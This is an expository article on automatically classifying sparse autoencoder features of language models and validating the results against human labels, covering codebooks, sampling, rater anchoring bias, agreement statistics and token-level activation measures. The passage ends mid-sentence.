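# Automated classification of sparse autoencoder features and its validation against human judgement

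## What sparse autoencoder features are and why people cannot inspect them all

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person might understand. These parts are called features. Some features respond to a single word, some to a topic such as immunology, and many to nothing anyone has been able to name. One SAE has thousands or millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers write programs to sort them into categories and describe what each one responds to. The programs make mistakes, and much of the research is about detecting those mistakes.

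### From text to activation vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer does a calculation, which can draw on earlier tokens, and adds the result to the list. The list's values for one token at one layer are called an activation vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, and each of its activation vectors has 768 numbers.

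Most neurons (single units inside a layer) in a model respond to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual hypothesis is superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm because few concepts are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

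### What the autoencoder computes

The SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and works in two steps. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with one entry per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder direction, and the more strongly $x$ points along it, the higher the feature's activation. The feature fires when its activation is above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation.

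As a small example, an SAE with three features receives the input vector $x = (2, 1)$. Feature A has encoder direction (1, 0) and bias −0.5, so its value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and it fires. Feature B has direction (0, 1) and bias −1.5, so its value is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. Feature C has direction (−1, 1) and no bias, so its value is −1, which also becomes zero. If A's decoder direction is (1.2, 0.6) and the decoder has no bias, the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1.2, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.9), which is close to the original. The encoder direction, which helps determine when a feature fires, can differ from the decoder direction, which determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction, as it does for A.

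Training adjusts all these weights to reduce a loss. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second charges for activity, which pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Other designs get sparsity by swapping the ReLU for a different function, for example one that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 of those features fired on a given token.

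The training loss does not measure whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce intelligible features, and it often does, but someone has to examine a feature to know whether it is intelligible.

### What a person looks at

Most people inspect a feature through its dashboard, a page of evidence about it. The largest public collection of dashboards is Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin. Its search tool covers more than 50 million features and other vectors. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, a dashboard shows summary statistics, the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, the text that activates it most strongly, and a box where users can test the feature on their own text.

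The top-activating examples are the snippets on which the feature takes its highest values, with each token shaded by how strongly the feature activates on it. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the example of a feature for idioms, with "nail" shaded in "hit the nail on the head". Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose top snippets all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example when describing the park beside it or a drive to reach it before sunset.

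An activation histogram shows how often a feature fires weakly, moderately and strongly, which helps readers avoid reading too much into the top snippets. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Someone who read only the strongest examples would overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic script.

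Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the feature's promoted tokens, which it makes more likely to come next.

Neuronpedia gives two explanations for feature 7939 in an SAE for GPT-2 small's layer 2 (counting from 0), both written by language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is "words related to categorization and classification", and GPT-4o mini's is nearly the same. The tokens the feature promotes include " categor" (score 1.25), " classify" (0.95) and "category" (0.87). They also include fragments that look like noise on their own but make sense as parts of longer words, such as "ically" in "categorically" and "otom" in "dichotomy". "anguage" is harder to explain. The feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it fires, is 0.014%. The dashboard uses 24,576 passages of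 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature fires roughly 440 times. A careful reader would check a sample of those firings, including weak ones, before accepting the explanation.

### The arithmetic of inspection

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three interpretability researchers as they sorted features with a purpose-built interface. Each label took between half a minute and just over a minute, depending on the person and the stage of the task. One of the study's authors also made a more careful pass over 233 features, with a language model's reasoning available to consult. This took about eight hours, or about two minutes per feature.

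The SAE that contains feature 7939 has 24,576 features. One person spending two minutes on each would need 819 hours, or about 20 working weeks, to inspect them all. Inspecting SAEs of the same size for all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, would take about 9,800 hours, or close to five years of full-time work. At one minute per feature, it would still take two and a half years.

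The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had 33,554,432 features. About 65% were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 400,000 hours, or 200 working years, to inspect the features from a single layer of a single model.

People therefore inspect only a sample of features. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator score 162 features and neurons, and called the method "labor intensive". In the *DECODE* sessions, each expert assigned final categories to about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier categorized the other 16,000 or so.

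Language models made it affordable to interpret more features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Much of the saving came from a cheaper way of testing explanations.

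Costs have not kept falling in later work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of writing explanations for a million features at $200. Running one test on each, with 100 examples, adds about $6,800 with Llama 70B or about $62,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features with GPT-4.1.

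The table compares these prices with the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts, and scales each one to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

| Method | Cost per feature | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| A person, two minutes each | $2.33 | $57,000 |
| Methods before 2024, as estimated by EleutherAI | $0.13 | $3,300 |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $21 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 | $140 |
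| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, GPT-4.1 | $0.09 | $2,300 |
| Paulo and colleagues, tested with Llama 70B | $0.007 | $170 |
| Paulo and colleagues, tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.06 | $1,500 |

The rows cover different amounts of work, so they don't form a price trend. Researchers have chosen stronger models and more testing, and most of the money goes to testing. In the 540-feature study, $45 of the $50 paid for scoring the explanations. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for Llama 70B, testing accounts for about 97% of the total cost.

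Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) conclude in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* that explaining every feature is infeasible, and that researchers should first select the features that matter for the behaviour they are studying. At the GPT-4.1 price of $50 for 540 features, explaining the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost about $1.1 million. Most university groups could not afford that, though the company that trained the model probably could.

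### Category, explanation and interpretability

"Interpreting" a feature can mean answering any of three questions, and people often don't say which one they answered. The first is what kind of feature it is, such as whether it fires on one token, on a topic, or at a position in the text. The answer is a category from a fixed list. The second is what in particular the feature responds to, and the answer is an explanation, usually a phrase. The third is whether the feature is interpretable at all, meaning whether there is any coherent pattern to find.

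Explanations of the same feature can differ. Feature 1566 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has four machine-written explanations on Neuronpedia. One is about the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, and the other three are about "Golden" in the names of awards, teams or other entities. The tokens the feature promotes include " retriever", "rod" and the Arabic word for "gate", all of which can follow "golden". This suggests that the feature responds to the word itself and promotes likely next tokens. If so, "fires on one word" would be a sound category for it, even though all four explanations are too narrow.

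A feature can also have a stored explanation even if it did not activate in any of the examples used to explain it. For feature 39 in the layer 2 SAE of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia stores a GPT-4 Turbo explanation that contains the statement that the neuron "did not activate for any tokens in the provided examples" and a guess that it responds to something absent from them. A count of features with explanations would include this one.

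The opposite case is a feature that looks meaningless until one checks its effects. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a family of small open models. It fires on function words and punctuation with nothing in common, so it cannot be interpreted from its inputs, but its effect is simple: it promotes tokens such as " her", " she" and " herself".

Some features have more than one good explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes an explanation, tests it on new text and revises it. For one feature, the system could not narrow the explanations to one, because "coding snippets and equations" did about as well as a description based on technical and scientific writing. The system flags such a feature as polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

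An accurate explanation can hide the fact that a feature's boundary is arbitrary. An expert in the *DECODE* study compared two features of Gemma-2-9B, one that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that fired only on "state". Both had faithful explanations, but the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Nobody would have noticed this exception by checking either feature alone. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes the general point that explanation scores measure the quality of the explanation, not whether the feature is a genuine part of the model's computation.

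### Why striking features mislead

The features people remember are the ones researchers chose to show. In the two Anthropic papers, Bricken and colleagues call their Arabic, DNA and Hebrew features cherry-picked, and Templeton and colleagues write that the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the others presented with it are not meant to be representative.

Features that make poorer examples are easy to find. Neuronpedia lists another feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 small with a density of 0.000%, no known activations, and promoted tokens such as "anches", "agues" and "ches". Promoted tokens are computed from the weights, so even a feature that never fires has them, and a reader looking for a theme among them may well find one. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 460 of the 4,096 features (11%) were either dead or so rarely active that the researchers left them out of the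 analysis.

Examples of features that fire cleanly on single tokens are weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the new features still fired cleanly on single tokens such as "span" or "file", though the researchers could make little sense of the others.

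Sampling more widely gives a more useful picture of how interpretable features are, and the results are sometimes encouraging. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, the annotator scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, and the median neuron scored 0. For the much larger Gemma-2-9B, *DECODE* used labels from three experts to estimate that 45% to 51% of features were well explained and roughly 45% fired on examples with no coherent pattern. These estimates are rough because classifiers extrapolated nearly all the labels from about a hundred features that each expert labelled by hand, and the extrapolated labels agreed poorly with the more careful reference set.

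## Choosing categories and having people label a reference sample

Before a program can sort features, people have to write a list of categories and label some features by hand. Researchers use these hand-labelled features, the reference sample, to set the program's thresholds and check its answers. If the category definitions are vague, two careful people will apply them differently, and no program can match both sets of labels.

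### The axes along which features differ

Most category lists draw on four properties: how often a feature fires, how broad its trigger is, whether it reflects the preceding text or influences the text that follows, and whether any rule covers its examples.

Firing rate looks the easiest property to code because a program can count it, but choosing the cut-offs is difficult. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) used 205 features from SAEs for two small open models to test methods of writing text that activates a chosen feature. It excluded features that fire on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%. For the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, it defined "low" density as firing on fewer than 0.1% of tokens and "high" as firing on more than 0.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it set both cut-offs about eight times lower because those SAEs have eight times as many features. Firing rate also depends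 on the corpus. One of the paper's low-density examples is a feature for Danish, which would fire constantly on Danish newspapers. A density category therefore means little unless the codebook (the written definitions that raters follow) names the corpus.

The trigger can be an exact token (" bank"), a word family ("bank", "banks", "banking"), a concept ("bank", "lender", "credit union") or a wider context (any word in a financial article). Graham and colleagues describe triggers on two scales: vocabulary diversity, which is how many different tokens activate the feature, and locality, which is whether it fires sharply on single tokens or across a whole paragraph. The scales are not interchangeable, since 16 of their features have a narrow vocabulary but fire over long stretches of text, and 12 have a broad vocabulary but fire on single tokens.

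It is easy to confuse a token with a word family. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) defines a single-token feature as one dominated by a single vocabulary item and its morphological variants, which seems to group "bank" with "banks". But one of the measures that implements this definition merges only tokens that differ in capitalisation or a leading space, so it counts "banks" as a different token. Two people could therefore classify the same feature differently if one followed the definition and the other followed the code.

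The term "semantic" is more ambiguous. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a feature that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" as a model example of a semantic feature, since the tokens are variants of one concept. Other researchers would call such a feature a spelling feature.

For the input/output axis, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes an input score. It takes sentences that strongly activate the feature, finds the token with the highest activation in each, and computes the share of those tokens that are also among the feature's promoted tokens. If the peak tokens are "bank", "banks", "Bank" and "lender", and the first three are also promoted, the score is 0.75. A high score suggests that the feature mainly carries information about what the model has just read. Features in early layers are harder to classify because, according to *From Input to Output*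 (2026), their promoted tokens often resemble the tokens that trigger them. In those layers, promoted tokens are poor evidence of how the feature affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* also has an output score, which is based on how the model's predictions change after an intervention on the feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines the output side differently. It uses GPT-4 to sort features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. A feature belongs under "prediction" if its activation correlates above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, 18% of features meet this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises that to 24%, and raising it to 0.7 cuts it to 11%, while the semantic share moves from 37% to 44%. The features are the same throughout,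 so the reported share of semantic features in a model depends partly on the threshold.

A rule can also cover only some of the examples. Guo and colleagues describe an ambiguous feature whose top tokens are "old", "ancient", "ran", "dark" and "cold". "Descriptive adjectives" covers four of the five, so a codebook has to specify whether that is enough.

### A feature for "bank"

None of the four trigger categories fits a feature that fires on a particular token only in a particular context. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" in "the bank raised its mortgage rates" but not in "we sat on the river bank". A rater who sees only its top-activating examples will choose "exact token", because they all contain the same token, but that label wrongly predicts that the feature fires on river banks. "Financial institutions" wrongly predicts firing on "lender", and "financial text" wrongly predicts firing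 on every word of an article about interest rates.

When a feature fires on a token only in certain contexts, researchers can record the token and the context condition as separate fields. Alternatively, they can set a precedence rule, for example that a feature sensitive to the sense of a word counts as a concept feature. Either approach works if they write it down before labelling starts. Raters also need to see snippets where the token appears but the feature does not fire, or they will have no reason to suspect that the context matters.

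Any list that mixes axes needs a rule of this kind. In the list that has both semantic and prediction categories, a feature that fires on "never", "suddenly" and "surprisingly" could go under either. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tell raters to choose the dominant category, to read tokens in context, and to write "Uncategorized" when the evidence supports no single interpretation. Their categories also show how much a list can depend on the research question, which in their case was why models infer connections between unrelated facts. Two of the categories, for grammatical structure and for task instructions, apply to every task. The others, such as "Company Identifiers" for an investment exercise, apply only to particular tasks.

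### A codebook that others can check

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, wrote an unusually explicit rubric for distinguishing features that respond to meaning from features that respond to the surface of the text. They wanted to know whether SAEs learn more meaningful features when trained on longer pieces of text. Their chunk-level SAEs encode the average activation vector over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens instead of a single token's vector. They trained all the SAEs, each with 65,536 features, on layer 21 of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

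The census used 1,000 features drawn at random from each SAE. For each feature, a judge saw ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document that the SAE had not trained on. The judge did not know the feature's SAE, number, or activation values. It had to assign one of three levels.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages |
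| 1 | A single rule about surface form, needing no context, explains at least eight |
| 2 | A single coherent concept, of meaning or function, accounts for six or more passages better than any other rule |

The rubric counts a rule as surface form if it rests on particular tokens or set phrases, named entities, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax or the spelling of programming terms. The judge also had to say separately whether one surface rule would be enough to explain the pattern. Related words can recur in the passages of a level 2 feature, as long as no single surface rule explains the pattern. The rubric forbids certain empty answers, such as saying that each passage stays on one topic. A feature passes only if it is at level 2, at least six passages match, and no single surface rule is enough to explain the pattern.

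The judge recorded the concept, the matching passages and a reason, so a sceptic can read the six passages listed and check whether they fit the concept.

In an ordinary token-level SAE, 172 of 1,000 features passed (17.2%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 20%). In the SAE trained to reconstruct chunk averages, 348 passed (34.8%, with an interval of about 32% to 38%). Chance in which features were sampled cannot explain the gap. Features that failed stayed in the denominator, so an SAE could not look better by having its worst features excluded.

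How high these figures are depends heavily on the rubric. Named entities count as surface form, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would probably fail. So would the "bank" feature, since all ten passages would contain "bank" and none would be about rivers. A feature that fails can still be interpretable, since level 1 features have a clear rule by definition. The levels also leave a gap, because a surface rule that covers six or seven passages fits too many for level 0 and too few for level 1. This doesn't affect the pass rate as long as the judge doesn't assign such features to level 2, but it would be a problem for anyone counting the features at each level.

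The comparison between SAEs is more reliable, because the same judge applied the same rubric to all of them. But the judge was a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it read whole passages without activation values, so it may have labelled features that respond to passages better than features that respond to one word. Human labels for a sample of the same features would show how far to trust the judge's labels.

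### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample from one layer is a poor basis for judging a classifier that will run on every layer. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 label features from GPT-2 XL, the share of lexical features fell from 55% at layer 0 to 5% at layer 44, while the share of prediction features rose from 5% to 37%. Researchers should therefore divide the features by layer and density band, and sample randomly within each cell. Four layers and three bands make twelve cells, so taking about 33 features from each gives a sample of about 400. Dead features have no examples to label, so it is best to count them and set them aside first.

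When a reference sample is divided into cells, it matters that the features within each cell are selected at random. Graham and colleagues sorted their features into 27 cells, three levels on each of three scales, but looked for interesting and varied features to fill them. That suits a benchmark, which has to cover many kinds of feature, but it cannot show how common each kind is.

Equal numbers per cell also distort any overall figure, unless the analyst weights the cells by their real size. Guo and colleagues had two graduate students check 100 features from each of GPT-4's five categories at every layer they studied. "Other" was therefore a fifth of the sample, though it holds only 8% of the features at layer 24. According to their table for that layer, human labels matched GPT-4's for 86% of syntactic features but only 62% of "other" ones. The plain average over the five categories is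 78.6%, and weighting by each category's real share gives 81%. (Their text puts overall disagreement at 14%, which fits neither figure.)

For each feature, raters need snippets from the whole range of activation strengths and some where the feature does not fire. Strong examples alone make a feature look more specific than it is, as with the Arabic-script feature. Where possible, the non-firing snippets should include the trigger token, to cover cases like "bank".

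At least two people should label the reference sample independently. If it has only a few hundred features, both can label all of them. With a larger sample, both can label a subset and one can label the rest. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of Arabic prompts, had two annotators label the same 500 prompts. They agreed well enough that a single annotator labelled the other 10,254. In *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a survey of competition systems, one annotator coded all 593 systems and a second coded a stratified 30%.

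Raters need to be able to answer "uncategorised", because forcing meaningless features into the other categories adds noise to them. But this answer tends to be the least reliable one. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators agreed on 51.1% of 1,000 Arabic social media posts, and the three most common types of disagreement all involved the leftover category. This is probably because such a category covers several situations. A rater labelling a feature may have found no pattern, two unrelated patterns, a clear pattern that the list omits, or too few examples to judge. Asking which of these applies takes a few seconds and helps the adjudicator resolve disagreements.

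Researchers should compute agreement before anyone discusses the disagreements. A third person can then settle them, as in the study by Mai and colleagues, and the reasons for them are worth tallying. The annotators for *SalamahBench* disagreed on 45 of the 500 prompts. In 28 cases they differed over whether the prompt was harmful, and in 17 over its category. A tally like this shows which definition needs work. If researchers rewrite the definition, they have to measure agreement again on new features, since they fitted the new wording to the old ones.

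The last step is to split the sample into a calibration set, used to choose thresholds and adjust prompts, and a test set, held out until the classifier is final. The split is needed because a threshold tuned on a set of features will look better on those features than on new ones. Copies of a feature should go in the same set, since testing on a copy of a calibration feature is easier than testing on a new feature. These copies can turn up in several layers. For 41% of the features at layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, Guo and colleagues found a match in another layer whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 would mean identical directions).

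### Why raters should not see the machine's label first

Showing raters the machine's label and asking them to correct it can pull their labels towards the machine's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged quotes from community conversations with themes from a codebook. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. These majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when other workers saw GPT-4's labels first.

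GPT-4's apparent accuracy rose too. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false alarms, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though its answers were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they did change the findings. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19.

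Checking a plausible answer takes less effort than producing one, and someone who has an answer in mind tends to notice the evidence that fits it. This can easily bias feature labelling, because ten loosely related snippets will usually fit a suggested theme about as well as they fit several others.

People also often miss suggestions that are plainly wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they believed an AI had read from company reports. The researchers had planted errors, and people caught 82% of wrong or misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of figures that did not fit the definitions in the instructions. A wrong feature category is usually an error of this last kind. The category "concept" looks plausible beside ten snippets about banks, and a rater has to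 check the codebook to see that it is wrong. People also flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right value themselves, which is a reason to have raters choose a category from scratch rather than giving them "accept" and "edit" buttons.

Shared suggestions also inflate the agreement between raters. Suppose two raters agree with each other, and with the machine, on 70% of features when they work alone. Now each accepts the machine's label without looking on a random half of the features. Both accept it on a quarter of the features, so they agree automatically there, and they still agree on 70% of the rest. Their agreement rises to 77.5%, even though each judges only half the features.

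This makes some published figures harder to interpret. The two experts who labelled features for Mai and colleagues agreed on 84.2% of them, but both could see GPT-4o's suggestions. The careful pass in the *DECODE* study has the same weakness, since its author could consult a language model's reasoning. Neither set of labels is necessarily wrong, and experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave open. But testing a machine's labels requires human labellers who have not seen them.

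The machine's label can still be useful after raters have recorded their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes from text, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement, and it included some examples that people had missed. When labelling features, a rater can save a blind label, look at the machine's, and record a second label if persuaded. Agreement should be measured using the blind label.

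### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of features on which two raters chose the same category, is easy to understand but can flatter them. If nearly all features belong to one category, two people who always choose it will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels at random. It equals the product of the two raters' shares for each category, summed over all categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

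If two raters sort 200 features into two categories and agree on 170, $P_o$ is 0.85. If both raters put half the features in each category, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If both put 90% in the same category, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17.

| | Balanced | 90% in category A |
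|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 85 | 165 |
| Both chose B | 85 | 5 |
| They differed | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the right-hand column, each rater assigned 20 features to B, but they agreed on only five. The low value therefore probably reflects real disagreement, though people sometimes treat it as a quirk of the formula. If B is "fires on a concept" and the aim is to find such features, these labels are close to useless, despite 85% agreement.

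Kappa is often noticeably lower than raw agreement because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two annotators for *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) judged whether texts were relevant to various social groups. They agreed on 93.6% of the texts for sexuality and 93.4% for skin tone, but kappa was 0.871 for sexuality and 0.725 for skin tone. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 50% for sexuality and 76% for skin tone.

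Kappa also depends on the number of categories. With five equally common categories, chance agreement is only 0.20, so 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.81. A study with five categories will therefore tend to report a higher kappa than one with two, even if its raters agree no more often.

PABAK, an adjusted version of kappa, removes the effect of unequal categories. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports it next to kappa and raw agreement. For two categories, PABAK is $2P_o - 1$, which comes to 0.70 in both columns of the table. It makes studies easier to compare, but it hides the failure on category B, so it should not replace kappa.

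The full table of counts, with one rater's categories as rows and the other's as columns, is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can compute the other agreement figures from it. Raw agreement and kappa, both with intervals, are the next most useful, along with a separate kappa for each category, since an average can hide poor agreement on one category. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* reports the lowest kappa alongside the mean for this reason, and its rare labels score lower. A paper should also give each category's share of the sample and of the whole SAE, because a sample with equal numbers per category can produce quite different agreement figures from a random one.

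Describing a kappa value with an adjective adds little, because scales differ. On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch, which *ISAAC* follows, a kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" and "almost perfect" starts at 0.81. On the scale in *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025), any kappa over 0.6 is "almost perfect".

### How many features to label

For a random sample of $n$ features, the 95% interval around a raw agreement of $p$ extends about

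$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. At 85% agreement and 100 features, that is 1.96 × √(0.1275 / 100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. With 400 features the margin is 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many features.

The formula applies only to the features used in the test. If researchers label 400 features and use half for calibration, the margin on the held-out half is about 5 points. To keep 400 for the test and have another 200 for calibration, they would need to label 600. At two minutes per feature, two raters who each label all 600 would need 40 hours in total, which costs $2,800 at the $70 an hour that the *DECODE* experts received.

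Kappa is less precise than raw agreement, especially when one category dominates. For the two 200-feature examples above, the standard large-sample formula gives intervals of about 0.60 to 0.80 in the balanced case and −0.02 to 0.36 in the unbalanced one. The second interval includes zero, so that pair of raters may be doing no better than chance. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the features many times with replacement, recomputes kappa each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *SalamahBench* reports its results this way, with 91.0% agreement (88.2% to 93.2%) and a kappa of 0.888 (0.855 to 0.918).

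The required sample size usually depends on the rare categories. If 5% of features respond to a wider context, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. Suppose the raters agree on 17. The simple formula gives an interval for the agreement rate of 69% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, which Wang and colleagues used for their census and which works better in small samples, runs from 64% to 95%. That is too wide to tell a good category from a mediocre one. Labelling 100 such features would narrow it to roughly 77% to 91%, but would require a random sample of about 2,000. Oversampling the cells where these features are likely to occur requires less labelling, as long as the analyst weights the results afterwards.

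## Classifying features from activation statistics

The least compute-intensive way to classify features is to run a corpus through the model and the SAE and count which features fire on which tokens. No language model has to read snippets of the activating text, so each feature takes almost no extra compute. The counts work well for identifying features that respond to single words and features that fire almost everywhere. They work much less well for determining whether a feature responds to a meaning or only to the words that usually express it.

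### How often and how strongly a feature fires

Take a corpus of $N$ tokens. Let $f_n$ be a feature's activation on token $n$, and let $M$ be the number of tokens on which it fires. Its activation density $\omega$ and its mean activation when firing $\mu$ are

$$\omega = \frac{M}{N} \qquad\qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n:\,f_n>0} f_n$$

Density separates dead features and constantly active ones from the rest, but it doesn't show what a feature responds to. Graham and colleagues' examples of high-density features include both a detector for the word "I" and a feature for mathematical text.

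The mean activation helps to identify features that only ever activate weakly. Its scale differs between SAEs and between layers, so a value of 5 can be strong in one SAE or layer and ordinary in another. Neither mean activation nor firing frequency identifies a feature's category, but both carry some information. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that don't reappear in SAEs with other seeds fire less often, on average, than features that do.

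Averaging over all tokens, including the zeros, gives $\omega\mu$, which mixes density and strength; it is safer to keep them separate. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) used this average to discard features while building a filter for harmful prompts, and called a feature dead if it scored 0.005 or less. By that rule, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 with a mean activation of 20 scores 0.002 and is discarded, while a feature that fires on a tenth of all tokens with a mean activation of 0.06 scores 0.006 and is kept. The rare, strong feature is probably more interesting, and Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that their dead set might contain useful features.

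### Which tokens a feature fires on

Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's firings that fall on vocabulary token $t$. Token entropy measures how widely the firings are spread:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires 90 times on " bank" and 10 times on " banks" has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. One that fires evenly on 50 tokens has an entropy of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is easier to picture. It is about 1.4 for the first feature and 50 for the second.

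Entropy is unreliable when a feature has fired only a few times, because the entropy of $M$ firings cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits. After 12 firings the maximum is 3.6 bits, so a rare feature for a broad topic will look narrower than it is.

The share of firings on the top token, $\max_t p_t$, can distinguish features that have similar entropies. Suppose one feature fires evenly on four tokens, and another has 80% of its firings on one token and the rest spread evenly over a hundred others. Their entropies are 2.00 and 2.05 bits, but their top-token shares are 25% and 80%. The second feature, unlike the first, is probably a detector for one token with some stray firings.

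Both statistics are computed only from the places where the feature fires, so they ignore occurrences of the token where it doesn't. A feature for financial banks that fires only on " bank" has a top-token share of 100%, and so does a feature that fires on every " bank" and on no other token. To tell them apart, one has to compute the share of all occurrences of " bank" in the corpus on which the feature fires. If that share is 60%, the feature's firing also depends on context.

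It also matters which firings go into the count. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses only the 20 strongest. One of its measures, lexical purity, is the share of those 20 that belong to the commonest token. Another, the gap ratio, compares the two highest activations:

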